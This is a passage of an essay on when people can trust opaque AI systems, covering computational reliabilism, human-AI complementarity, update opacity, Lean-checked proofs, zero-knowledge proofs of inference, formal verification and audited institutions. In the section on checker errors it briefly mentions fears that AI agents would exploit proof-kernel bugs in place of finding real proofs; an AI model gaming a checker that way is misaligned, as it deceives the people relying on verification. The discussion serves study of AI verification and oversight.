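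Under London's demanding standard of testing, regulators would approve each system only for tasks supported by evidence, much as they approve drugs for particular illnesses. Developers would test it on several datasets and then compare it with usual care in a trial that follows new patients and measures outcomes that matter to them. A good score on old records would not be enough. The comparison with aspirin has another limit. Aspirin keeps working in the same way, while many black-box systems change as they receive new data, as Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) point out in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*.

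### Asking more of machines than of people

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold machines to a standard of transparency that people don't meet. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an applicant, but those reasons don't describe what happened in the officer's brain. They may not even be true, because people often misjudge their own motives and make up respectable reasons afterwards. One researcher quoted in the paper says that much depends on the first few seconds, and that a well-groomed young applicant does better than a dishevelled one.

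Zerilli and colleagues' main example of the double standard is a 2018 report by a committee of the British House of Lords. The committee opposed deploying any AI system that would substantially affect a person's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. In fields such as law, medicine and finance, it wanted regulators to have the power to require more transparent systems, even if they were somewhat less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues object that the people who now make these decisions can't explain themselves to that standard either.

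They support a right to explanations, but of the kind that people give one another. To describe this kind, they borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays home on Saturday, it helps to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house, but not to hear about her neurons. By the same reasoning, a rejected borrower needs to know the few facts that counted against her, not the network's weights.

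Psychologists have found that people ask for more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill answers that the double standard is justified even if people are as opaque as machines. Human minds evolved slowly and in similar environments, so their hidden processes are stable and much alike. AI systems change quickly, and developers build them from very different data for very different goals. People have learned to look for the ways a racist manager discriminates, but a network's discrimination might take a new form and be hidden in a new way. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a higher standard for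 algorithms in some situations.

The difference Hill points out is real, but it most directly supports a demand for more evidence, which need not come from looking inside the network. A ward manager knows roughly what mistakes tired nurses make, so she can learn a lot about a new nurse from a few supervised shifts. She has no such background knowledge about a new network. The hospital could make up for that by inspecting the network, testing it for longer and on more varied patients, or both.

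### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán has turned the reliability view into a general theory. In epistemology, reliabilists such as Alvin Goldman hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that it is raining without knowing anything about the retina. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends this idea to algorithms under the name "computational reliabilism", and sets out two ways of justifying belief in an output:

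- through transparency: someone shows, directly or indirectly, the path by which the algorithm reached the output, and the person has reason to believe that this was the path;
- through reliability: a reliable algorithm produced the output, meaning one that gives true outputs most of the time because people specified, coded and maintained it with the help of reliability indicators.

"True" here means good enough for the purpose at hand. Reliability is a tendency to be right across an appropriate range of cases, and a past score is only evidence of it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine and express this point as a comparison of probabilities, which can be written as follows:

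P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that has been lucky)

A program that calculates chemotherapy doses might get its first twenty right by luck. Those twenty are evidence that the next will be right only if something about how people built and tested the program makes luck an unlikely explanation. Reliability indicators are meant to provide grounds for doubting that luck explains the results. An indicator is any method, metric, skill or practice outside the algorithm that gives reason to think the algorithm is reliable. Durán sorts indicators into three types.

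Indicators of technical performance include accuracy, error rates, sound handling of data, and validation against clinical records. Durán gives Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, as an example of a system that lacked them. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, its error messages were cryptic, its operators had too little training to interpret them, and it had no backup mechanism to contain a software fault. An assessor could have learned most of this from records and a demonstration.

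Indicators of scientific practice concern whether a system draws on accepted concepts, theories and expertise. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used a system called BenevolentAI to search for existing drugs that might help, and it suggested baricitinib, a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. It used a "knowledge graph", a map of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, which linked baricitinib to proteins that help the virus enter cells. Durán imagines a twin system that suggests the same drug from statistical patterns alone. Researchers should not accept the twin's suggestion until clinical trials and other knowledge of the disease support it.

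Social assessment is the testing and debate through which scientists, users and the public accept or reject a system. After the baricitinib proposal, other doctors warned that the drug could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, especially in people with poor immunity. The team behind the proposal accepted limits on its use, and research continued. Durán also counts the asthma rule as a case of social assessment, because doctors judged a statistically accurate model unreliable for their purpose.

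Durán gives no fixed weights or order for the indicators and admits that they can conflict. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma present this openness as a strength. They say their theory does not offer one solution for every case, and that assessors can add indicators, such as a measure of a system's uncertainty about its own output. But this openness also makes it hard to say when a system has failed. A supplier with excellent accuracy figures and no outside scrutiny could present the indicators that favour it and call the others less relevant.

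The theory also uses "justified" in an unusual way. Taken literally, Durán's definition makes a nurse justified in believing a reliable alarm even if she has seen no evidence that it is reliable. This is closer to what the first section called well-grounded trust. To find out whether the alarm is reliable, someone still needs its test reports, its data records and an account of what its designers built into it. Computational reliabilism therefore does not require a readable network, but it depends heavily on outside-the-box access.

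### The network that sorted faces

In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 ID photos. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by police. According to Durán, the network picked out traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and classified each face as "criminal" or "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean it was right about 95 per cent of the time, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks pairs of cases. The share of correct classifications depends on the threshold and may be lower.

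Wu and Zhang also assigned the labels at random and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about chance level, which suggests that the original network had found a real difference between the two sets of photos. Changing the network's design barely changed the accuracy. Wu and Zhang announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

Durán accepts that Wu and Zhang's network has good results by most technical standards, but he denies that anyone is justified in believing its verdicts. A system can predict well and still misdescribe its subject, as Ptolemy's astronomy did with the motion of the planets. Crime is a legal and social category, and Wu and Zhang did not connect their two labels to established research on crime or the psychology of criminals. Because these indicators of scientific practice are missing, the network is unreliable on Durán's version of the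 reliability view, which requires much more than accuracy.

He argues that seeing the network's inner functions would not help. Suppose researchers could trace a verdict completely, from the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth to the label "criminal". The trace would show that the network had applied its rule correctly, but it would give no reason to think the rule has anything to do with crime. Citing the functions that produced a verdict as grounds for believing it is circular.

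In a footnote, Durán gives a possible defense of post-hoc explanations. An explanation might reveal that the network ignores everything scientists consider relevant to crime, and experts could then compare its features with what they know. Doctors did much the same with the asthma rule. This defense seems right, because seeing the rule can give people good reason to reject a verdict even when it can't give them enough reason to accept one. In this case, though, critics didn't need to see the weights, only to know that the network's sole input was a photo and that "criminal" meant wanted or convicted. An explanation would be more useful for a system with plausible inputs, such as the ward alarm's pulse and blood pressure readings.

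Durán and Jongsma also argue against explanations that come from a second algorithm. If an algorithm highlights the parts of a mole that supposedly led a network to diagnose skin cancer, doctors need a reason to believe that it describes the network correctly. If the algorithm is opaque too, doctors have the same problem with it as with the network. This argument doesn't affect Rudin's readable models, which need no second algorithm. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves and make more accurate decisions with it.

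Véliz and colleagues noticed that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. They present a theory that does not require it, but in the same article call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable. In response, Durán and Jongsma repeat that the theory doesn't require opening the algorithm, but do not explain why they had called transparency necessary.

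### Validation as a rule for regulators

*Beyond Explainability* (Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel, 2025) argues that regulators should make validation, meaning evidence that a system's outputs are reliable, consistent and robust, a central requirement. The paper argues that explanations can give people a false sense of understanding and lead them to accept bad advice, and that validation is more practical for complex systems because it focuses on outcomes.

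They sort systems by whether each is valid and whether it is explainable. A system that is both is the ideal, though they think this is often limited to simple models or low-stakes uses. For valid but opaque systems, they propose liability rules and incentives for openness. They would place explainable systems that lack enough testing in "sandboxes", where regulators and developers can try them under supervision. Opaque systems that have not been shown to be valid would need audits and stress tests before use, and some would be banned.

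This classification is useful once a regulator knows which systems are valid, but finding that out is usually the hard part. Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel also give an example that supports the opposing view: if a credit-scoring system penalises some groups because of biased data, people who cannot see how it works may be unable to find or challenge the source of the bias. They do not want validation to be used to excuse secrecy, and would require developers to invest in explanations where the costs are reasonable. They leave open how far anyone can assess the validity of systems that keep changing. Their proposal is therefore more moderate than their article's title suggests, since it keeps explanation and adds tests before and after deployment, with outside auditors.

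### Believing a result and acting on it

Even a perfectly justified belief does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma make this point themselves with the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in premature babies. For safety, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never develop the infection. Both groups can accept the same prediction and still disagree about which risk is worse, and knowing how accurate the algorithm is does not resolve that disagreement.

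Véliz and colleagues think opacity makes this problem worse, because it can hide value judgements inside what looks like a factual result. If a black box recommends a course of chemotherapy, the patient and doctor may be unable to tell how it weighed a longer life against pain. Durán and Jongsma blame the lack of choice instead of the opacity. They want such a system to rank several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each, so that doctor and patient can choose.

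Their remedy helps, but a ranking also depends on a standard of what is best. If developers trained the system to maximise five-year survival, they could tell the patient so in one sentence of its documentation. If they trained it to imitate doctors' past choices, it may have learned those doctors' values without anyone writing them down.

Véliz and colleagues also warn of automation complacency, the tendency to overestimate an automated system's reliability. In their response, Durán and Jongsma agree that doctors' use of these systems needs more study. They want doctors to understand the input data and its quality, judge whether an output is reasonable, and notice when their own skills are declining, but do not expect them to become programmers. Blackman, in a 2025 review of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical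 tool that lacks explanations.

### When clinician and system disagree

When a specialist and an opaque system recommend different treatments, reliabilism suggests following whichever is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that people often don't know which is more reliable, and that the answer can change with the group of patients they consider. An alarm might be more reliable than nurses across the whole hospital but less reliable for patients with kidney disease. If the patient is an elderly woman with kidney disease, the hospital could compare the alarm and the nurses on all patients, on elderly women or on kidney patients, and no rule determines which comparison should count. More accurate systems will make the overall comparison easier to settle, but they won't necessarily make it easier to choose the group.

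Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, shift the question by treating the person and the system as a single process. On their definition, a patient or regulator is justified in accepting the pair's joint prediction if and only if a reliable interaction produced it. One indicator of reliability is "complementarity", which means that the pair makes a smaller error than either would alone:

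L(team) < min{L(human), L(AI)}

Here L is the error on cases whose outcomes are known. Complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A perfect system is reliable even though no team can beat it, and a team of two poor predictors may do better than either alone and still be poor. Complementarity is also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of more than 100 studies, in which teams often beat people working alone but on average did not beat the better of the person and the AI. In prediction tasks, teams did significantly worse than the better of the two.

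Ferrario and colleagues also subtract the cost of working together, using the formula

net gain = min{L(human), L(AI)} − L(team) − λc

where c is the cost and λ is the smallest improvement that the institution demands per unit of cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that nurses alone misjudge 12 patients in 100, the alarm misjudges 10, and the two together misjudge 7. The gain is 3 patients. If joint review takes an extra 60 minutes and the hospital wants at least one error avoided for every 30 minutes, it needs a gain of 2, so the net gain is 1 and the arrangement is worthwhile.

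A person and an AI can be reliable together even when the AI alone is not. In one example, a student, Jack, uses a chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes in mathematics. He asks for intermediate steps, tries extreme cases and compares the results with his textbook. His classmate Lloyd has some reason to accept the answers because Jack has a record of catching errors. This works because Jack can check the steps in mathematics, whereas a nurse looking at a score of 0.81 has no steps to check.

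The team approach helps the hospital more than the nurse. The hospital can test a policy, such as calling a doctor whenever the nurse is worried or the alarm goes off, and keep it if patients do better. But no one can measure how well the nurse and the alarm complement each other until the outcomes are known, so the nurse can't use that measurement to decide whether to believe the alarm in a particular case.

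### A track record that belongs to an earlier version

Test results describe a particular version of a system in a particular setting, and both can change. Véliz and colleagues imagine a cancer system that has learned, correctly, to expect severe disease in a district with a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the system may start to overestimate severity, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have harmed anyone. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials, not Durán and Jongsma's indicators, could reveal the error. Durán later lists experiments and testing among the indicators of social assessment, so the two sides disagree less than it seems.

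Developers can update a system to keep up with such changes, but Hatherley argues that this creates "update opacity", where even experts who inspect the system cannot explain why an update changed its output for the same input. For example, a doctor might enter a patient's findings and receive one diagnosis, then enter identical findings for a second patient after an update and receive a different one. The newer version may be better on average but still wrong about the second patient. If two hospitals update their copies on their own data, the copies could give her different diagnoses for the same findings on the same day.

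Retesting doesn't solve this, because average accuracy doesn't show which cases changed. Suppose the old version was right about 900 patients in 1,000 and the new one is right about 920. The update may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40 new ones. Developers can measure this with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Here it is 860/900, or about 96 per cent. In the other 4 per cent, a doctor's experience with the old version would lead her to trust an answer that is now wrong. Hatherley cites research in which the joint performance of people and AI dropped sharply after updates and recovered only as users learned how the new version behaved.

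He considers several remedies and finds limits in each. Developers could explain why the two versions disagree, but this would again only approximate what happened inside them. They could issue an "update card" listing changes in performance and training data, but a card describes the system in general and gives the doctor little information about a particular patient. If updates came every other day, nobody could keep the cards current.

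Ferrario and colleagues include how updates are managed among their indicators of social assessment. They want institutions to track versions, tell users what has changed, monitor results and repeat validation when necessary. Alvarado, a critic, argues that failures are difficult to diagnose from outside. In reply, Ferrario and colleagues again point to monitoring, which should make failures detectable, and describe access to the internals as one contribution to reliability that is often optional. Monitoring may show that an alarm has started to miss patients without showing why, so the hospital might have to switch it off before anyone can repair it. The hospital also has to know when the software is updated. If the supplier retrains the alarm without telling anyone, the nurse will be relying on the track record of software that the ward no longer uses.

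## The view that results should come with proofs anyone can check

The supplier could rule out that kind of silent replacement by sending each score with a proof of which version produced it. Some computer scientists would apply this idea widely. They want the producer of a result to supply evidence that others can check by a simple procedure, without having to understand or trust the producer.

It takes some effort to work out whether 8,051 is prime. But if someone claims that it isn't and gives 83 and 97 as its factors, anyone can confirm this by multiplying them. The factors are a certificate, meaning evidence that makes a claim easy to check, however hard the evidence was to find. The check is the same whether the factors came from a mathematician or a neural network.

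The alarm's score of 0.81 has no such certificate, because no calculation that night can confirm that the patient will need intensive care. The idea works best in mathematics, and it is hard to say how far it extends to other fields.

### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It is 17 million lines long, and reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 197 days. Mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct the next day.

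They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a formal language in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for the certification:

- Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
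- Dozens of people compiled the 17 million lines without errors and got the same file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The certifiers therefore had to trust the statement, the kernels and the logic the kernels apply. They did not have to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic, and nobody had to read the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

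The statement also came before the proof. It appeared in July 2025 in Loeffler and Stoll's *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so nobody could have changed it to fit what Claude managed to prove.

People knew the proof was correct before they could explain it. Rubinstein began a human-readable guide, and by 22 November the draft had 265 pages. The draft reduced the hypothesis to thirteen other claims and proved none of them outright. Three days later, Anthropic staff and Claude posted a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines, which six proof-checking kernels accepted. So neither the AI nor its argument had to be transparent to the people who certified this one result.

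### Errors in the checker

A certificate can be trusted only as far as the program that checks it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with the help of AI, that Lean's kernel accepted. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. He and his colleagues had a fix ready within an hour of receiving a report of the bug.

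A second kernel, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt independent checkers, and knows of no case where one caught an error the main kernel had missed. Paulson compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find it has broken down too.

The details support independent checking more than that comparison suggests. The disproof relied on two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected it. When an OpenAI researcher used an AI specialised in security to search the main kernel for more mistakes, nanoda caught every one the AI found.

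Lean's developers have since added kernels that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche. Claude wrote it under the supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner, and also wrote a proof that it is consistent, meaning it can never accept a proof of a false statement. The original kernel checked that proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. This check is slightly circular, but a false theorem would now have to get past several programs with different histories. A translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against faults in the software that runs it. The certifiers used both versions on the Riemann proof.

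Some people feared that AI agents would exploit kernel bugs because that is easier than finding real proofs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

### Proving the wrong statement

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement is the one they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

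An expert would spot that error at once, but other statements are much longer. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest theorems in mathematics. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully. A proof can also cover less than people assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

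Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that a checked Lean proof may differ from the written proof that an AI supposedly translated. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, it is still true. But readers can't conclude that the written proof works, so anyone who wants to learn from it has to check it separately.

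### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Most decisions about people have no correct answer that a proof checker could confirm. People can still ask whether an agency applied the same rule to them as to everyone else. Lawyers call this consistency procedural regularity. Lawyers and computer scientists have worked out how an agency could prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule or anyone's personal data.

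They use the example of the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people, and in the 2012 lottery programming errors led the department to announce incorrect results. Publishing the software would not settle these doubts. It draws new random numbers each time it runs, so outsiders could not repeat the draw, and many applicants don't want anyone to know that they applied. The department could instead proceed as follows:

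1. Before the lottery, it publishes a cryptographic commitment to its software. This is a short string of characters computed from the file, and it works like a sealed envelope. It reveals nothing about the contents, but if the department later produced a different file, the string would not match.
2. It publishes commitments to the applications and to a secret random number of its own.
3. Officials draw another random number at a public ceremony. The software combines the two numbers into a "seed" and computes all its random choices from that seed, so the same applications and seed always give the same winners.
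4. The department announces the winners with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed software, run on the committed applications with that seed, produces exactly this list.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they are at random, shows them again, and asks a friend whether he swapped them. If she answers correctly twenty times in a row, he can be confident that the balls differ, because someone who couldn't tell them apart would do this only about once in a million attempts. He still doesn't know which ball is red. Cryptographers use random challenges in a similar way to test claims about a computation.

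If officials later face a lawsuit, a court can order them to open the envelopes. Until then, the public knows only that one program, fixed in advance, handled every application. The public can't tell whether the program is fair or lawful, since one that rejected everyone from one district would also pass. Nor can it tell whether officials slipped in applications from people who don't exist.

Officials can also prove some facts about the rule itself, for instance that reversing an applicant's gender would not have changed the decision. This proof rules out only direct discrimination. The three-rule list for Broward County would pass the same test for race, despite the racial disparity in its errors.

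### What it costs to prove a model's output

The same tools can link an output to a particular neural network. When the hospital finishes its trial of the ward alarm, the supplier could publish a commitment to the alarm's weights. Every later score would come with a proof that those weights produced it from the patient's readings. If the supplier retrained the alarm without telling anyone, it could not produce valid proofs for the new scores, and the hospital would know that its trial had tested a different version.

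Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) makes a similar case for chatbots. Users can't tell whether a reply came from the model they asked for or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted.

Until recently, generating such proofs took too much computation to be practical. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) estimates that general-purpose proving takes 100,000 to 1,000,000 times as much computation as running the program. Systems designed for neural networks have less overhead. *zkComposer* (2026) tested one of them, zkGPT, on 64 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The model generated the tokens in 94.55 milliseconds, and the proof took 147.7 seconds.

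Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents one and compares it with the other, Anthropic's FlashProve. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives FlashProve's overhead.

| System | Size of model | Speed of proving | Cost relative to running the model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | about that of GPT-2, a 2019 model | 64 tokens in 147.7 seconds | about 1,560 times | *zkComposer* |
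| FlashProve | 400.7 billion weights | about 111 tokens a second | 70 to 95 times | Solberg; Pogorelec |
| Sable | 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times | Solberg |

The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things. Sable covers a whole reply, including the random choices made in generating it, for 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof covers only one token. According to Solberg, whose system competes with it, FlashProve also doesn't check random choices and would accept a truncated reply as complete.

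The model in the proof also differs slightly from the original. Ordinary hardware rounds numbers differently depending on the order of the calculations, while a proof needs a calculation that always gives exactly the same result. Solberg therefore converts the model to whole-number arithmetic. On one set of texts, the converted model's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3 per cent of the time. On two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals. A hospital that wanted such proofs should run its trial on the converted alarm, since nurses would be using that version.

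Weaker proofs take less time to produce. An older system, zkLLM, needs 388.3 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that commits to the whole run in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only the values along a path through the network. Checking a path is quick, but it gives less assurance than a proof of the whole calculation.

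Researchers are also working on proofs of training, which could eventually show an auditor which records a supplier used. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the proving time for a 512-token sample rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, excluding the time to commit to the weights.

None of this is routine yet. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review that predates FlashProve and Sable, found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference. Even if proofs were effortless to produce, they would show only where a score came from. The nurse would know that the approved alarm had computed 0.81, but she would still need the hospital's trial to know how reliable that score is.

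### Proving how a network behaves on every input

Engineers can use formal verification to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region they describe. For the ward alarm, they might try to prove that whenever the pulse is above 140 and the systolic blood pressure is below 70, the score is above the paging threshold, whatever the other 98 readings are. Testing can only sample such a region, because even if each of the 98 readings could take just two values, there would be 2⁹⁸ combinations.

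A tiny network shows how the proof works. It has two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)
h₂ = max(0, y − x)
output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick method works out the range of each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because the method doesn't take into account that the two units can't both be above zero at once. The engineer can fix this by considering two cases. If x is at least y, then h₂ is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, then h₁ is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. The output therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the claim.

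Each unit that might be zero or positive can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical methods depend on ruling out most cases without examining them.

The best-known early success concerned ACAS Xu, which advises drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Its original version looked up the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 hidden units, which together took up less than three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of these networks. For most of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. The program disproved another property by finding an input that violated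 it.

Researchers have since moved on to far larger networks, and the benchmarks in their annual competition have included an image classifier with 138 million weights. But a proof about a larger network doesn't necessarily cover a wider range of inputs. Proofs about image classifiers usually concern tiny changes to a single picture. Within that small range, most units are either always zero or always positive, which leaves few cases to check. The ACAS Xu proofs covered wide ranges of distance, angle and speed, but for very small networks.

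### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a collision-avoidance network is not yet a proof that aircraft won't collide, since that also depends on the sensors, the pilots and the wind. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed to include the surroundings in the proof. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components:

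- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Like the Riemann proof, the proposal would let people use an AI's work without trusting the AI. A powerful and opaque AI could design a system and find the proof, and people would rely only on the world model, the specification and the checking.

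The main objection is that few real harms can be put into a specification. Nobody has a statement of what a good ward alarm does that is as precise as the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had agreed on for generations. An alarm could easily satisfy a rule that it must never miss a deteriorating patient by paging a nurse about everyone every fifteen minutes. A limit on the number of pages prevents that, but someone then has to decide how many missed patients are acceptable. Someone also has to define "deteriorating". If the definition is based on what happened to past patients under usual care, the system can repeat the asthma error and still have a valid proof. In the terms of the first section, a proof can verify a system without validating it. Harms such as deception or unfair treatment are even harder to define.

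The world model raises a similar problem. London's contrast between medicine and structural engineering suggests that a patient is much harder to model than a bridge. A guarantee based on a poor model of patients would be of little use in treating real ones.

Supporters can reply that a specification doesn't have to cover every harm. A proof that a drone will never leave its permitted airspace is useful even if nobody can define everything else the drone should avoid. A guarantee can also be weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. These replies are convincing for machines with narrow tasks in well-understood surroundings. For broader tasks, supporters hope that AI will help to write the world models and specifications. People would then have to check what it wrote, and they could easily fall behind, judging by the 5,600 lines of definitions behind Axiom's theorem.

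### Shorter proofs from better understanding

Zero-knowledge proofs let a person check a network's result without seeing the network itself. But someone writing a proof about the network's behaviour can make it much shorter by understanding the network.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that very small language models, trained to pick the largest number from a list, reached at least a certain accuracy. The most direct way is to run the model on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) runs, and the total grows 64-fold with each number added to the list. Someone who knows how the model finds the largest number can cover many lists with a single argument.

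*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. A researcher turns an explanation of the model into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the model's weights. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the guarantee is still valid but lower than it needs to be. Researchers can therefore also use the method to judge explanations, because a good one gives a guarantee close to the model's real accuracy without much computation.

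Gross and colleagues studied only one-layer models, and they call their evidence that understanding shortens proofs preliminary. They also ran into a problem that would probably be worse in larger models. An explanation never accounts for everything in a network, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder causes the largest possible error. If ten parts each leave an unexplained error of up to 0.1, the proof must allow for a total error of 1, although independent errors would usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3 or less. With enough parts, the guarantee becomes worthless. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might have to settle for guarantees about the typical case.

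If the result holds for larger models, the supplier could give the hospital a proof about the alarm's behavior without revealing its weights, by running the accuracy calculation inside a zero-knowledge proof. But the supplier probably couldn't produce that proof for a network its own engineers didn't understand.

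## The view that trust belongs to audited institutions

If a hospital can't get such a proof, its managers will mostly judge organisations when deciding whether to buy the alarm. They will ask who tested it, who paid for the tests, and what the supplier stands to lose if its figures are false. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, compare this with flying. Passengers trust an aircraft maker because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, not because of the maker's publicity about safety. Von Eschenbach's patient, who trusts a doctor who trusts a technician, is in much the same position.

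On this view, the nurse has good reason to rely on the alarm if the supplier and the hospital make claims that outsiders can check and that hold up when checked.

### Claims that outsiders can check

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general case in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. Public bodies were publishing more than ever, but she saw little sign that people trusted them more as a result. She argued that deception damages trust more than secrecy does, and that large amounts of unsorted information only confuse people unless they can assess it. If the supplier sends the hospital 40,000 pages of test logs, the managers learn almost nothing. They could follow up a single page stating that the alarm caught 90 of 100 deteriorating patients at a named hospital and naming the doctor who counted them.

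Brundage and colleagues turn this into a programme for AI. They define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely it is to be true. "We take patient safety seriously" doesn't qualify, but "the alarm misses fewer than one deteriorating patient in ten" does. The standard is looser than the one a proof checker applies, since Brundage and colleagues expect degrees of confidence and rarely certainty. They describe three kinds of mechanism that would make developers' claims easier to check:

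- institutional: outside audits, "red team" exercises in which people try to make a system fail, bounties for anyone who finds a bias or safety flaw, and shared reports of incidents;
- software: audit trails that record how developers built and used a system, interpretability, and methods of training a model without exposing people's private data;
- hardware: chips with security features that protect data and models, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and computing power for academics who want to test companies' claims.

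The mechanisms depend on one another. An audit trail is useful to the hospital only if someone independent can confirm that the supplier didn't edit it. Brundage and colleagues call the institutional mechanisms foundational because people are ultimately responsible for what AI developers do. They also accept that some important claims can't be verified, and that a developer could make only true claims and still hold bad values or offer no redress to the people it harms.

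### Safety cases

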